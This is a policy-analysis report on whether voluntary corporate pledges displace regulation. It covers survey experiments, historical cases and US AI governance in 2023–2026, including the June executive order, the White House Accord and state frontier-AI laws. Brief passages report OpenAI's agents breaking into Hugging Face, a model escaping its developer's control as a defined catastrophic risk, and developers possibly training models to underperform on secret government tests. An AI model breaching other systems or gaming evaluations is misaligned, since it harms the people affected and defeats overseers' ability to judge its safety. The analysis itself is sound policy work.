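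The researchers measured support for each rule on a scale from 0 to 100. The next table shows how far support fell from its level before respondents heard of a pledge. The ranges cover the results for the first, second and third issues each respondent considered.

| Group | Whole industry, ambitious | Whole industry, modest | Half the industry, ambitious | Half the industry, modest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
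| Audubon affiliates | 20–21 | 13–16 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| Petition signatories | 17–19 | 10–13 | About 1 | About 0 |
| Officials, first sample | 11–12 | 7–10 | Between a fall of 2 and a rise of 1 | Between a fall of 2 and a rise of 1 |

The share of the industry that joined a pledge had a much larger effect than the pledge's ambition. Among Audubon affiliates, moving from half the industry to all of it lowered support for regulation by a further 11 to 18 points, while making an industry-wide pledge more ambitious lowered it by only 4 to 7. Among the officials, ambition made a difference of just 1 to 4 points. Ordinary Americans also supported regulation less when companies made a pledge, especially if the whole industry joined, but they responded similarly to modest and ambitious pledges.

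An industry that wanted to forestall a law while conceding little would do better to have every company make an easy promise than to have a few make a demanding one. In Malhotra's (2019) simulations of the political contest over a law, supporters of regulation dominated in 68 percent of cases with no pledge, 16 percent with a modest industry-wide pledge, and 4 percent with an ambitious one. The modest pledge thus achieved about four fifths of the ambitious one's reduction. Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing "may be effective", and suggests that outside bodies should audit what companies do and tell the public. Because the percentages come from a simulation, they are better evidence of the relative importance of a pledge's breadth and its strictness than of any real bill's chances.

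In the second sample of officials, the last few companies to join had a large effect on support for a strict rule. Support fell by 1 to 4 points when half the industry took part, 4 to 5 at 75 percent, 7 to 11 at 95 percent, and 12 to 16 when everyone joined. These ranges again cover the separate results for each issue in the order people saw them.

### Whether a pledge needs the whole industry

In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that pledges reduced demand for regulation "only when nearly all companies" took part. In the published abstract, they claimed only that the effects were strongest when all companies joined. The data support the later wording, because the order of the questions probably exaggerated the difference between full and partial participation.

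Half of the respondents heard about the industry-wide pledge first, so the half-industry pledge may have disappointed them. Among Audubon affiliates, the half-industry pledge lowered support by 3 to 6 points when they heard about it first and had practically no effect when they heard about it second.

A stricter comparison uses only the first pledge each person saw on the first issue. An industry-wide pledge lowered support among Audubon affiliates by 17 to 19 points, and a half-industry pledge lowered it by 6 to 8. Among the first sample of officials, the pledges lowered support by 9 and 4 points, respectively. These estimates are less certain because they use fewer answers, but a partial pledge probably has some effect.

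The researchers also checked whether asking people for an opinion before mentioning a pledge had changed their later answers. In March 2018 they ran two more experiments on American adults, one about insecticides with 2,016 people and one about tuna with 2,012, and asked only some participants for an opinion first. The results were nearly the same either way.

### What the answers say about real laws

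Only about 9 percent of the officials invited for the first sample replied, and about 6 percent for the second. Most of those who replied worked in local government. Federal officials and staff made up 11 percent of the first sample and 6 percent of the second, or roughly 100 and 36 people. Malhotra and colleagues found no substantial difference between levels of government in the first sample, but this is weak evidence about members of Congress.

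The surveys also made pledges seem more reassuring than they often are. Respondents had to assume that companies took the promised steps, and no critic told them that the steps were inadequate or that companies might stop. In a real debate, campaigners would make both criticisms, though companies would also advertise the pledge.

Respondents could support or oppose only a drastic rule, usually a ban. Someone who stops supporting a ban on plastic containers after a pledge that all of them will have 70 percent recycled content might still support a law that requires the 70 percent. A fall in support for the ban is therefore evidence that a pledge can displace a strict law, but little evidence about whether it would displace every law. The pledge could even help legislators agree on a moderate law.

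Changing one's mind about a ban can also be reasonable, because a ban does less good if companies have already dealt with much of the problem. Maxwell and colleagues assume citizens will notice this. Ordinary Americans' indifference to a pledge's depth is more worrying, because it suggests that many people judge a pledge by who has joined, without working out how much of the problem would remain.

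A Swiss study, *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021), also found that companies' own initiatives could lower public demand for rules on how companies behave in other countries. This makes it less likely that the American results depend on one country or on environmental bans.

Two other studies often cited in this discussion tested the effects of household actions and government policy, rather than company pledges. In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived* (2017), Werfel asked people in Japan to report the energy-saving steps they had taken, which made them less likely to support a carbon tax. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that support for a carbon tax also fell when they mentioned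 a mild government policy that enrolled households in green electricity unless they opted out. Both results suggest that people want strong measures less when they think something easier is already working, but neither shows that people would believe a company's pledge.

Support for the tax recovered when Hagmann and colleagues told people how little the mild policy would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Campaigners might likewise restore support for a law by explaining how little a corporate pledge requires, but that would need a separate test.

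No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI companies' pledges reduce support for AI laws. Researchers could adapt the design used for environmental issues by telling participants that either all or half of the leading developers have safety frameworks, and that these frameworks require either outside tests or only the company's own judgement. They should also offer a moderate law alongside a strict one. They would need to describe how many companies take part carefully, because only twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a framework by December 2025. If people respond to AI pledges as they did to environmental ones, hearing that every major developer has signed should reduce support for a law more than hearing that three fifths of the signatories have published a framework.

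### Pledges that followed a defeated bill

Experiments can show that a pledge changes opinions, but only actual cases can show whether legislators then act differently. A first step is to check whether the pledge came before the law failed.

Bill Clinton's administration proposed taxes on energy in early 1993, including one on carbon, but met such strong resistance that it gave up by June. Later that year it announced a climate plan built on subsidies and voluntary programmes, including $200 million a year to encourage energy-efficient technology. Lyon argues in *Regulation* that governments tend to create such programmes when they can't get anything stronger. His formal model in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) likewise treats them as potentially weak tools for use when opposition has made a tax politically impossible.

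On this account the tax had already failed before the voluntary programmes began, so they did not displace it. But the expectation of such a programme could make the next bill harder to pass. If a tax would cost an industry 10 and its defeat would bring subsidies worth 2, defeating it is worth 12, so the industry has reason to lobby harder against it. Lyon adds that the prospect of subsidies gives companies less reason to regulate themselves in the meantime.

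Industries are more likely to make their own pledges while a law is still possible. The American chemical industry created Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster, and Lyon describes forestalling excessive government intervention as a key aim of the programme. The industry association required all its members to take part, the arrangement Malhotra and colleagues later found most effective. This is good evidence of what the industry wanted, but it does not show that the programme prevented a particular law.

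### The German industry declaration of 1995

A German agreement comes closer to direct evidence because the exchange was open. In March 1995, the main associations of German industry pledged to reduce their energy use or carbon dioxide emissions relative to output. In return, the federal government held back a planned ordinance that would have required companies to use waste heat. It also said it would give voluntary action priority over new climate rules.

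The pledge required less than it appeared to. Industry had chosen 1987 as the starting point for its reductions, so it could count improvements it had already made. The year after the pledge, it responded to criticism by moving the starting point to 1990. Even then, the closure and modernisation of old East German factories after reunification helped industry meet its targets. In the model's terms, citizens who credited the pledge with the whole reduction would have overvalued it.

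The exchange makes it fairly likely that the declaration delayed a specific rule. It is less clear that Germany would otherwise have adopted the ordinance as planned, because industry had been fighting it for years and might have defeated or weakened it anyway. Mandatory climate measures still followed. Germany introduced an environmental tax reform in 1999, with reduced rates for manufacturers, and European emissions trading began in 2005. The reduced rates could mean that voluntary action weakened the eventual law, but governments often grant manufacturers such relief to protect exports.

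### Online advertising in 2000

A regulator can welcome a pledge and still ask for a law, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did with the Network Advertising Initiative. The Initiative was a group of companies that placed advertisements across many websites and tracked visitors to infer their interests. In 2000, after discussions with the FTC, the group published principles on telling people about the tracking and letting them opt out.

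The FTC praised the principles that July but recommended that Congress also legislate, because a voluntary code could not bind companies that refused to join, entered the market later or left the group. The commission therefore judged the pledge partly by how much of the industry it covered, as the officials in the experiments did. But it still wanted a law when most of the industry had joined, and many of those officials did not.

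Congress did not pass a general online privacy law. In 2001 a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon for such legislation and that the agency would concentrate on enforcing existing laws. Much had changed besides the pledge, including the administration, the finances of internet companies and, after the September 2001 attacks, Congress's priorities. As the FTC had warned, the advertising initiative also shrank when members left or went out of business.

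So the case is weak evidence of displacement. The pledge did not satisfy the body that knew it best, and Congress had several other reasons to do nothing. The principles could still have given opponents of a bill a useful argument.

### The carmakers' agreement and the law of 2009

European carmakers made a pledge that was easier to check. In 1998 their association agreed with the European Commission to cut new cars' average carbon dioxide emissions to a stated level by 2008. Japanese and Korean manufacturers soon made similar commitments, so the pledges together covered nearly the whole market. Judging by the experiments, they should have been very effective at forestalling a law.

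The voluntary agreement apparently forestalled a law for several years, while the European Commission relied on it and monitored progress. Emissions fell, but too slowly. In 2007 the Commission concluded that the industry would miss its target and proposed legislation. The European Union adopted binding limits in 2009, with financial penalties for manufacturers that exceeded them.

The delay was at most about eleven years, which assumes the Union could have passed a comparable law in 1998. Member states with large car industries would have resisted, so the delay may have been much shorter. The case fits Egorov and Harstad's account, in which hoping for voluntary action avoids the cost of a law but postpones the law.

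The agreement took the place of a law for some years, but it also helped prepare the law that replaced it. Regulators spent a decade collecting data on average emissions per kilometre, and the binding limits used the same measure.

The carmakers' target had a number and a date, so the Commission could show that they were going to miss it. If they had promised only to reduce emissions "sufficiently", they could have argued for years about whether they had succeeded. Most AI safety frameworks are closer to this vaguer kind of promise. A vague pledge may forestall a law for longer than a precise one, because supporters of the law can't point to a clear failure.

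### A pledge that made a stricter rule easier

A company may also want its voluntary action to lead to a law. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, by 1999. After new evidence of the damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont, the largest producer, volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. In June 1990 governments amended the protocol to end production by 2000.

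Lyon's article in Regulation says that many people credited DuPont's decision with encouraging the tighter standard. By volunteering to stop making CFCs, the company showed governments that substitutes were feasible and that a complete phase-out would cost less than they had feared. DuPont also stood to gain more than its rivals, because CFCs earned low profits and it was well ahead in developing the substitutes.

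In the earlier example, campaigning for a law worth 10 costs 8, so a pledge worth 2 is enough to forestall it. But suppose the pledge also shows that the law is practical, which weakens the opposition and reduces the cost of campaigning to 5. The law would still add 8 to the pledge's 2, so citizens would now have good reason to press for it.

DuPont acted alone and expected to profit from a strict rule, whereas the German and European associations acted for whole industries, including the companies with the most to lose. A pledge from one leading company is therefore more likely to lead to a law than one negotiated by an entire industry, if the leader has found a cheaper way to comply and wants its competitors to face the same requirement.

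## Voluntary AI commitments and the missing federal law in the United States, 2023 to 2026

AI developers made their first joint promises to the White House in July 2023, and by December 2026 Congress still had not passed a general AI safety law. The United States is therefore the closest real case for the claim that weak pledges displace stricter rules. But as with online advertising in 2000, several other things could have stopped Congress. The events of 2026 help distinguish these possible causes, because reporters recorded who opposed each proposal, the date, and the stated reason.

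### The binding rule of 2023

The first pledges did not prevent a binding rule. In October 2023, three months after the companies signed, President Biden issued an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers of models above a capability threshold share their safety test results with the government before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Donald Trump repealed the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. The rule therefore ended because of an election, and the pledges probably had little to do with it.

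Congress did less. A bipartisan Senate working group recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but little followed, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). AP adds that Congress has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies, and that a bipartisan bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly. Given that record, Congress might well have passed no AI law even without the companies' promises.

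### How 90 days became 30

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The Trump administration was by then considering a government review of such models before release. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full the leaked text of the draft order that Trump rejected in May. Under that draft, developers could give the government access for up to 90 days or decline, and one clause ruled out any mandatory licence. The text contradicts The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, which describes the draft as a mandatory 90-day review.

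An earlier draft may have been mandatory. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* refers to a mandatory draft, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cites an unnamed source who said some people in the negotiations had pushed for a mandatory system. If such a draft existed, the administration had already dropped it by 21 May, when Trump was due to sign the voluntary version.

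Trump did not sign that one either. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had each spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026). Trump said he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China.

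Sacks reportedly told Trump that AI companies were already cooperating with the government. This is the clearest example in the American record of someone using voluntary action to argue against something firmer. For some years, developers had let the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine their models, and Görgen puts the number of evaluations before release at 40. But the proposal Sacks opposed was also voluntary, so his argument helped hold off a more formal voluntary arrangement, not a law.

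He also feared that a voluntary review would one day become mandatory. Though he opposed regulation, he agreed with Karnofsky that voluntary commitments can be prototypes for law, and he wanted to stop this one for that reason. Opponents often exaggerate where a measure might lead, so his fear is weak evidence about what would have happened. But it does show that not everyone close to the decision saw a voluntary scheme as a safe way to avoid regulation.

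On 2 June Trump privately signed a revised order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its text is nearly the same as the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR found only two notable differences in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), shown in the second and last rows of this table.

| | Leaked May draft | Signed order |
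|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access before other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who decides which models qualify | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Director of the NSA |
| Mandatory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Commerce Department's part in the consultation | Through the head of its standards institute | Through the Secretary of Commerce and the head of the institute |

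Under the order, the NSA uses a classified test to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access, and help choose the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get access next. This improves on frameworks in which developers set their own thresholds, because an outside body sets this one, but a developer whose model crosses it has no duty to do anything.

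Cutting the review period from 90 days to 30 mattered more than the small change in wording suggests. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that developers had recently released six models within three months, so a 90-day review could have held up one model until its successor was ready. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days. Sacks called the cut "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. If he was right, taking part would cost developers little money. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the order "gets the balance right", and Google and Anthropic also welcomed it, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026).

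Barely a day after the order was signed, AI companies were lobbying harder for federal legislation, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, and Altman was promoting a plan that included mandatory review of models. If the companies had accepted the order to forestall a law, we would expect them to have told Congress that the order was enough. They wanted a federal law, though not necessarily a strict one, mainly because of the growing number of different state laws, which a voluntary federal scheme did nothing to simplify.

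Some Democrats may have become less willing to negotiate. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told Semafor that before the order "we were willing to talk". Asked whether Congress could pass something that year, she answered "It's June". Many in her party preferred to wait for an election that might put them in charge of the bill.

### A framework that outsiders could not read

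The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details with developers. On 4 August, officials reviewed a draft at the White House with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Smaller AI companies were also unhappy, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

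The administration may have had good reason to keep part of the framework secret. A company that knew the NSA's test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and the questions might help an attacker. But neither risk would justify hiding the basic rules, such as what a developer agrees to hand over and what happens if officials find a serious problem.

Secrecy makes it harder for the public to decide whether it still needs a law, because outsiders cannot find out what the companies have agreed to do. Customers also cannot treat the contents of a secret framework as proof of safety, although a developer could still advertise that the government had examined its model.

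### Whether "voluntary" was the right word

Some critics thought the framework was too strong. In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the progressive think tank argues that developers could no longer really refuse to take part. Its case depends on the order of events:

- On 2 June, Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing.
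- On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access.
- On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said that it had done so at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news".
- On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release, which followed the next day.

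OpenAI's statement is good evidence that a government request changed what the company did, but weaker evidence that it gave way because it feared being treated as Anthropic was. OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway, since it also sells to the government and had its own reasons to be careful with a powerful new model. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the lack of limits on the president's power, which he could use to favour some companies over others. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute raised a similar concern about companies in conflict with the administration.

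If the critics are right, the June scheme is a poor test of the effects of weak voluntary commitments. Developers would be complying because officials had shown they could take a model off the market, and the scheme would be fairly stringent whatever its written terms. It would also differ from ordinary licensing, in which applicants can usually read the criteria and challenge a refusal in court.

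The same argument gives legislators a different reason to act. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the government temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with disclosure and court review. A voluntary scheme can therefore increase demand for a law if people come to think the officials running it need restraining as much as the companies do.

The administration considered going further and circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation of leading AI companies, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had also stalled.

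### The White House Accord

Pressure on Washington grew in September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. An Anthropic researcher resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

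On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, are not among them. In two pages, the accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

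1. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls.
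4. An independent committee of the company's board should oversee the work and receive reports from both sets of auditors.

These layers could improve company practice where Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between what developers did and what they could copy from one another. But the accord, as Mascellino describes it, sets no threshold at which a company must delay or withdraw a model. It also creates no legal requirements and carries no penalties, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk its reputation. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

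The text says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). This is more tentative than the 2023 commitments, which were to lapse once regulation took over. Officials could quote the sentence in support of a law, but those who don't want one could point out that it sets no date and doesn't require anyone to propose a bill.

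### What happened in Congress that day

On the same day, the Senate failed in two ways to advance AI legislation. Neither Roll Call nor Mascellino gives the time of the signing, but the rest of the sequence is fairly clear.

| Time on 29 September | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:43 a.m. | Semafor reports that the bipartisan Senate talks are at a standstill |
| Around lunch | Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, eat with AI executives at the White House, while the Senate declines to consider a bill from Mark Warner |
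| After lunch | Johnson speaks to reporters about the industry's principles, and Trump joins him |
| Later in the day | The White House releases the signed text |
| 6:38 p.m. | Roll Call publishes its account |

Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune. Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill."

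The bill was in trouble almost two weeks before the accord was signed, so the signing cannot have been the cause. On 10 September Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) said that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far it should go. By 16 September the chance to act before the election was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026). Senators might have lost interest in a bill because they heard that an accord was coming, but Cruz gave a different reason, and he and Klobuchar had been disagreeing about the bill's contents.

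Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, made a separate attempt on the Senate floor. His bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. It would have required frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. The review would have been longer than the one in the June order, and companies could not have refused it.

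Roll Call confirms that Cruz blocked Warner's bill. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote unless a senator objects, so the episode does not show how many senators opposed the bill. Senators often make such requests knowing they will fail, to put an opponent on record. Warner's bill didn't yet have a number, and it would probably have failed that day with or without an accord.

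Cruz said that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he preferred a role for independent judges. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating in haste. Roll Call does not report him using the accord as an argument, although he had an obvious opportunity. Doing so would have been some evidence of displacement.

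Johnson came closer to what critics fear, which is that politicians will offer pledges in place of laws. Outside the White House, he promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no bill, and praised the industry's statement of principles for its internal controls and layers of review. But he had said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, so the accord gave him a new argument for a position he already held.

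Other legislators were not satisfied. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for enormous stock market listings would regulate themselves at their shareholders' expense. Josh Hawley, a Republican, called that day for mandatory testing before release. Thom Tillis, also a Republican, thought asking companies which rules they could work under might be a first step and lead to some form of certification. His view is close to the prototype hypothesis.

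### Why there was no bill to sign

Trump came out against new rules on 14 September, two weeks before the accord, saying that existing powers were adequate. This suggested that he would not sign a bill, as Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) noted. He also called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax. Legislators have less reason to accept a painful compromise if they expect the president to veto the bill.

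His opposition may also explain the accord. A president who rejects regulation but faces public alarm has good reason to ask companies for a pledge. The pledge and the lack of a law would then have the same cause, so they would occur together even if the pledge had no effect on Congress. Similarly, Clinton's voluntary climate programmes followed the failure of his energy tax.

But presidential opposition does not explain why the senators failed to agree among themselves. On the day Trump dismissed the need for new rules, Thune said Congress could guard against the more serious threats without losing the AI race. Cruz still said on 29 September that he wanted to move forward.

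The congressional calendar caused some of the delay. When Trump made his remarks, the House had only that week left before a break that would last until after the election, according to WLRN. The House would therefore have been away if the Senate had passed a bill in late September. Congress can move quickly in an emergency, as AP notes it did in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Schatz said the Senate should return early if AI caused a catastrophe before the election, and should otherwise take up the issue in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He evidently did not think the summer's incidents were serious enough to cancel the break.

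The dispute over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, probably did more to prevent an agreement. The Senate negotiators were considering a duty for developers to take reasonable care, and government auditors to test their products. The government might also have gained the power to block unsafe models, though companies could have challenged its decisions in court. But Reuters reports that part of the same proposal would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks. A senator who liked the new duties might reasonably have refused to give up existing state laws to get them. Cruz and the administration had favoured preemption for two years, so this disagreement was much older than the accord, and the accord could not have settled it.

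The dispute over preemption and federal powers explains why senators had no agreed bill, and the calendar explains why they could not keep negotiating until they had one. If they had agreed on a bill, Trump's opposition would have been the next obstacle. The accord had almost no effect on whether there was a law before the election. If the six companies had refused to sign anything on 29 September, the talks would still have been at a standstill and the House would still have been away, so there would almost certainly have been no law by then.

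The longer history of voluntary action is harder to dismiss. Companies had been submitting models for testing since before Trump returned to office, and Sacks cited this cooperation in May to argue against the executive order. Similar arguments may have influenced members of Congress in private. No bill is publicly known to have failed for this reason, but legislators do not always explain why they drop a subject.

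### The midterm elections

AI was still a political issue in the elections of 3 November, five weeks after the accord. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice of candidate, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

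The poll is only a rough guide to demand for an AI safety law. It combined AI with data centres, which some voters oppose because of their electricity use or effect on the neighbourhood. Voters could also have been worried about jobs without having an opinion on frontier models. A single poll taken after the accord can't show what voters would have said without it. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, pledges lowered support for strict rules most when the whole industry joined, and the accord covers most of the leading American developers. The accord may have had a similar effect on people who heard about it, but nobody appears to have measured support for an AI law before and after the signing.

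Most of what legislators did suggests that demand for new rules continued to grow. In November, House Democrats and Republicans formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members, to help write bills and respond to incidents. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, was making her FRONTIER Act more demanding and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Democrats also planned to investigate how AI companies had disclosed safety incidents. These members would have had little reason to do any of this if they had thought the accord was enough.

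Incoming committee chairs promised a good deal of oversight, including of AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House, according to a list of their statements published by Tech Policy Press. But oversight would not itself produce a law, and the new majority had not agreed on who would write one. Hakeem Jeffries, expected to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming chairs were lobbying against it to protect their committees' authority. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI.

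Trump also remained in office after the election and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers (290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes). On the results above, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would usually need 60 votes, and so four Republicans, just to bring an ordinary bill to a vote in the Senate. If 2027 also passes without a federal law, these vote requirements could explain why, even if the accord had no effect.

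### Deadlines after the election

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the accord's signatories and announced dates for some of the steps. According to CNA (2026), the White House's statement lists SpaceX rather than Musk's xAI, which had signed the accord.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
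| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so the auditors may at first have little to check against. The last step is also weaker than the others, because a company that tried and failed to hold the board meeting would not have broken the commitment. Still, the dates make the accord more precise than most safety frameworks.

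The timing fits the finding by Maxwell and colleagues that companies do more voluntarily when regulation looks more likely. A month after voters elected a Congress more interested in AI rules, the companies agreed to a schedule whose first deadline falls just before that Congress meets. They could then tell the new committees that they already had auditors and that a law was unnecessary. But the task force may have needed two months to organise a meeting, and CNA reports no company linking the dates to the election.

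The same steps could also make a law easier to pass. Once six companies have outside auditors and board committees, a bill that requires both will cost them little, and they may want their competitors to bear the same expense. DuPont was in a similar position when governments decided to end production of CFCs. The steps would do less to help a bill that went much further, for example by giving the government 45 days to review each new model, because the accord would provide no evidence of what such a review costs.

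From 1 January, legislators will be able to check the first promises by asking each company who its outside auditor is. That is much easier to establish than whether a company has "sufficiently" reduced a risk. The accord now has dates, as the European carmakers' agreement did, but the only results it requires are a team, an auditor, a process and a set of standards that the companies may write themselves.

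## How developers' own frameworks are written into law

Three states had already written similar standards into law by the time six companies signed the White House Accord. California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, New York followed that December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which began as a voluntary document. Each developer still decides what its framework requires.

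### Enforcing a promise without raising it

Suppose two developers test whether their models help novices plan a biological attack in a safe simulation. Developer A's framework requires safeguards once 10 novices in 100 succeed, and Developer B's requires them once 40 do. In both tests, 20 in 100 succeed. The law requires each developer to follow its own framework, so only Developer A must add safeguards.

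| | Own threshold | Result | Release without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10 in 100 | 20 in 100 | Illegal |
| Developer B | 40 in 100 | 20 in 100 | Legal |

The models are equally dangerous, but the state can fine only A, the developer that promised more. The law makes A's promise more reliable, but not B's. It also gives A a reason to raise its threshold to 40, or to replace the number with a word such as "significant", because a strict threshold now risks a fine as well as a delay.

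A might accept that risk, because customers have better reason to believe a promise that a court can enforce. But this helps A only if customers compare frameworks, and there is little evidence yet that they do.

To deal with the problem, legislators could set a minimum themselves, say 15 in 100, so that both developers would have to act. Or they could appoint someone to judge whether each developer's threshold is good enough. None of the three states did either.

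### Who has to publish a framework

The three laws share most of their text. They apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only large developers need a framework, and a developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A smaller company that trains such a model must publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The main penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so smaller ones face no matching fine for breaching these duties.

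A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

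The definition excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a general AI model. A developer therefore can't avoid the definition by showing that a rival's model gives the same help, which makes it stricter than Meta's "uniquely enable" test. An attorney general could argue that a threshold based on comparison with rival models doesn't identify catastrophic risks as the law defines them. A court might disagree, because the laws don't specify how good a threshold has to be.

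### What the framework must contain

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, lists ten topics that a framework must cover:

- national, international and industry standards
- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- mitigations
- review before release or extensive internal use
- the use of outside evaluators
- updates to the framework
- security of unreleased model weights
- response to serious incidents
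- internal governance
- risks from the developer's own use of its models

California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each one. On capability, all three laws refer to "thresholds used by the large frontier developer", so they start from whatever thresholds the developer uses. A developer that set its threshold at 90 novices in 100 would have covered the topic.

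The laws still raise the standard for companies that had promised little or ignored their own promises. Any Seoul signatory that never published a framework will now need one if it qualifies as a large developer. A large developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A developer that skipped this report, as xAI skipped the model card for Grok 4, would break the law regardless of what its framework required.

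Internal use also matters, because OpenAI had not released the model that breached Hugging Face. A framework that applied only at release would not have covered it.

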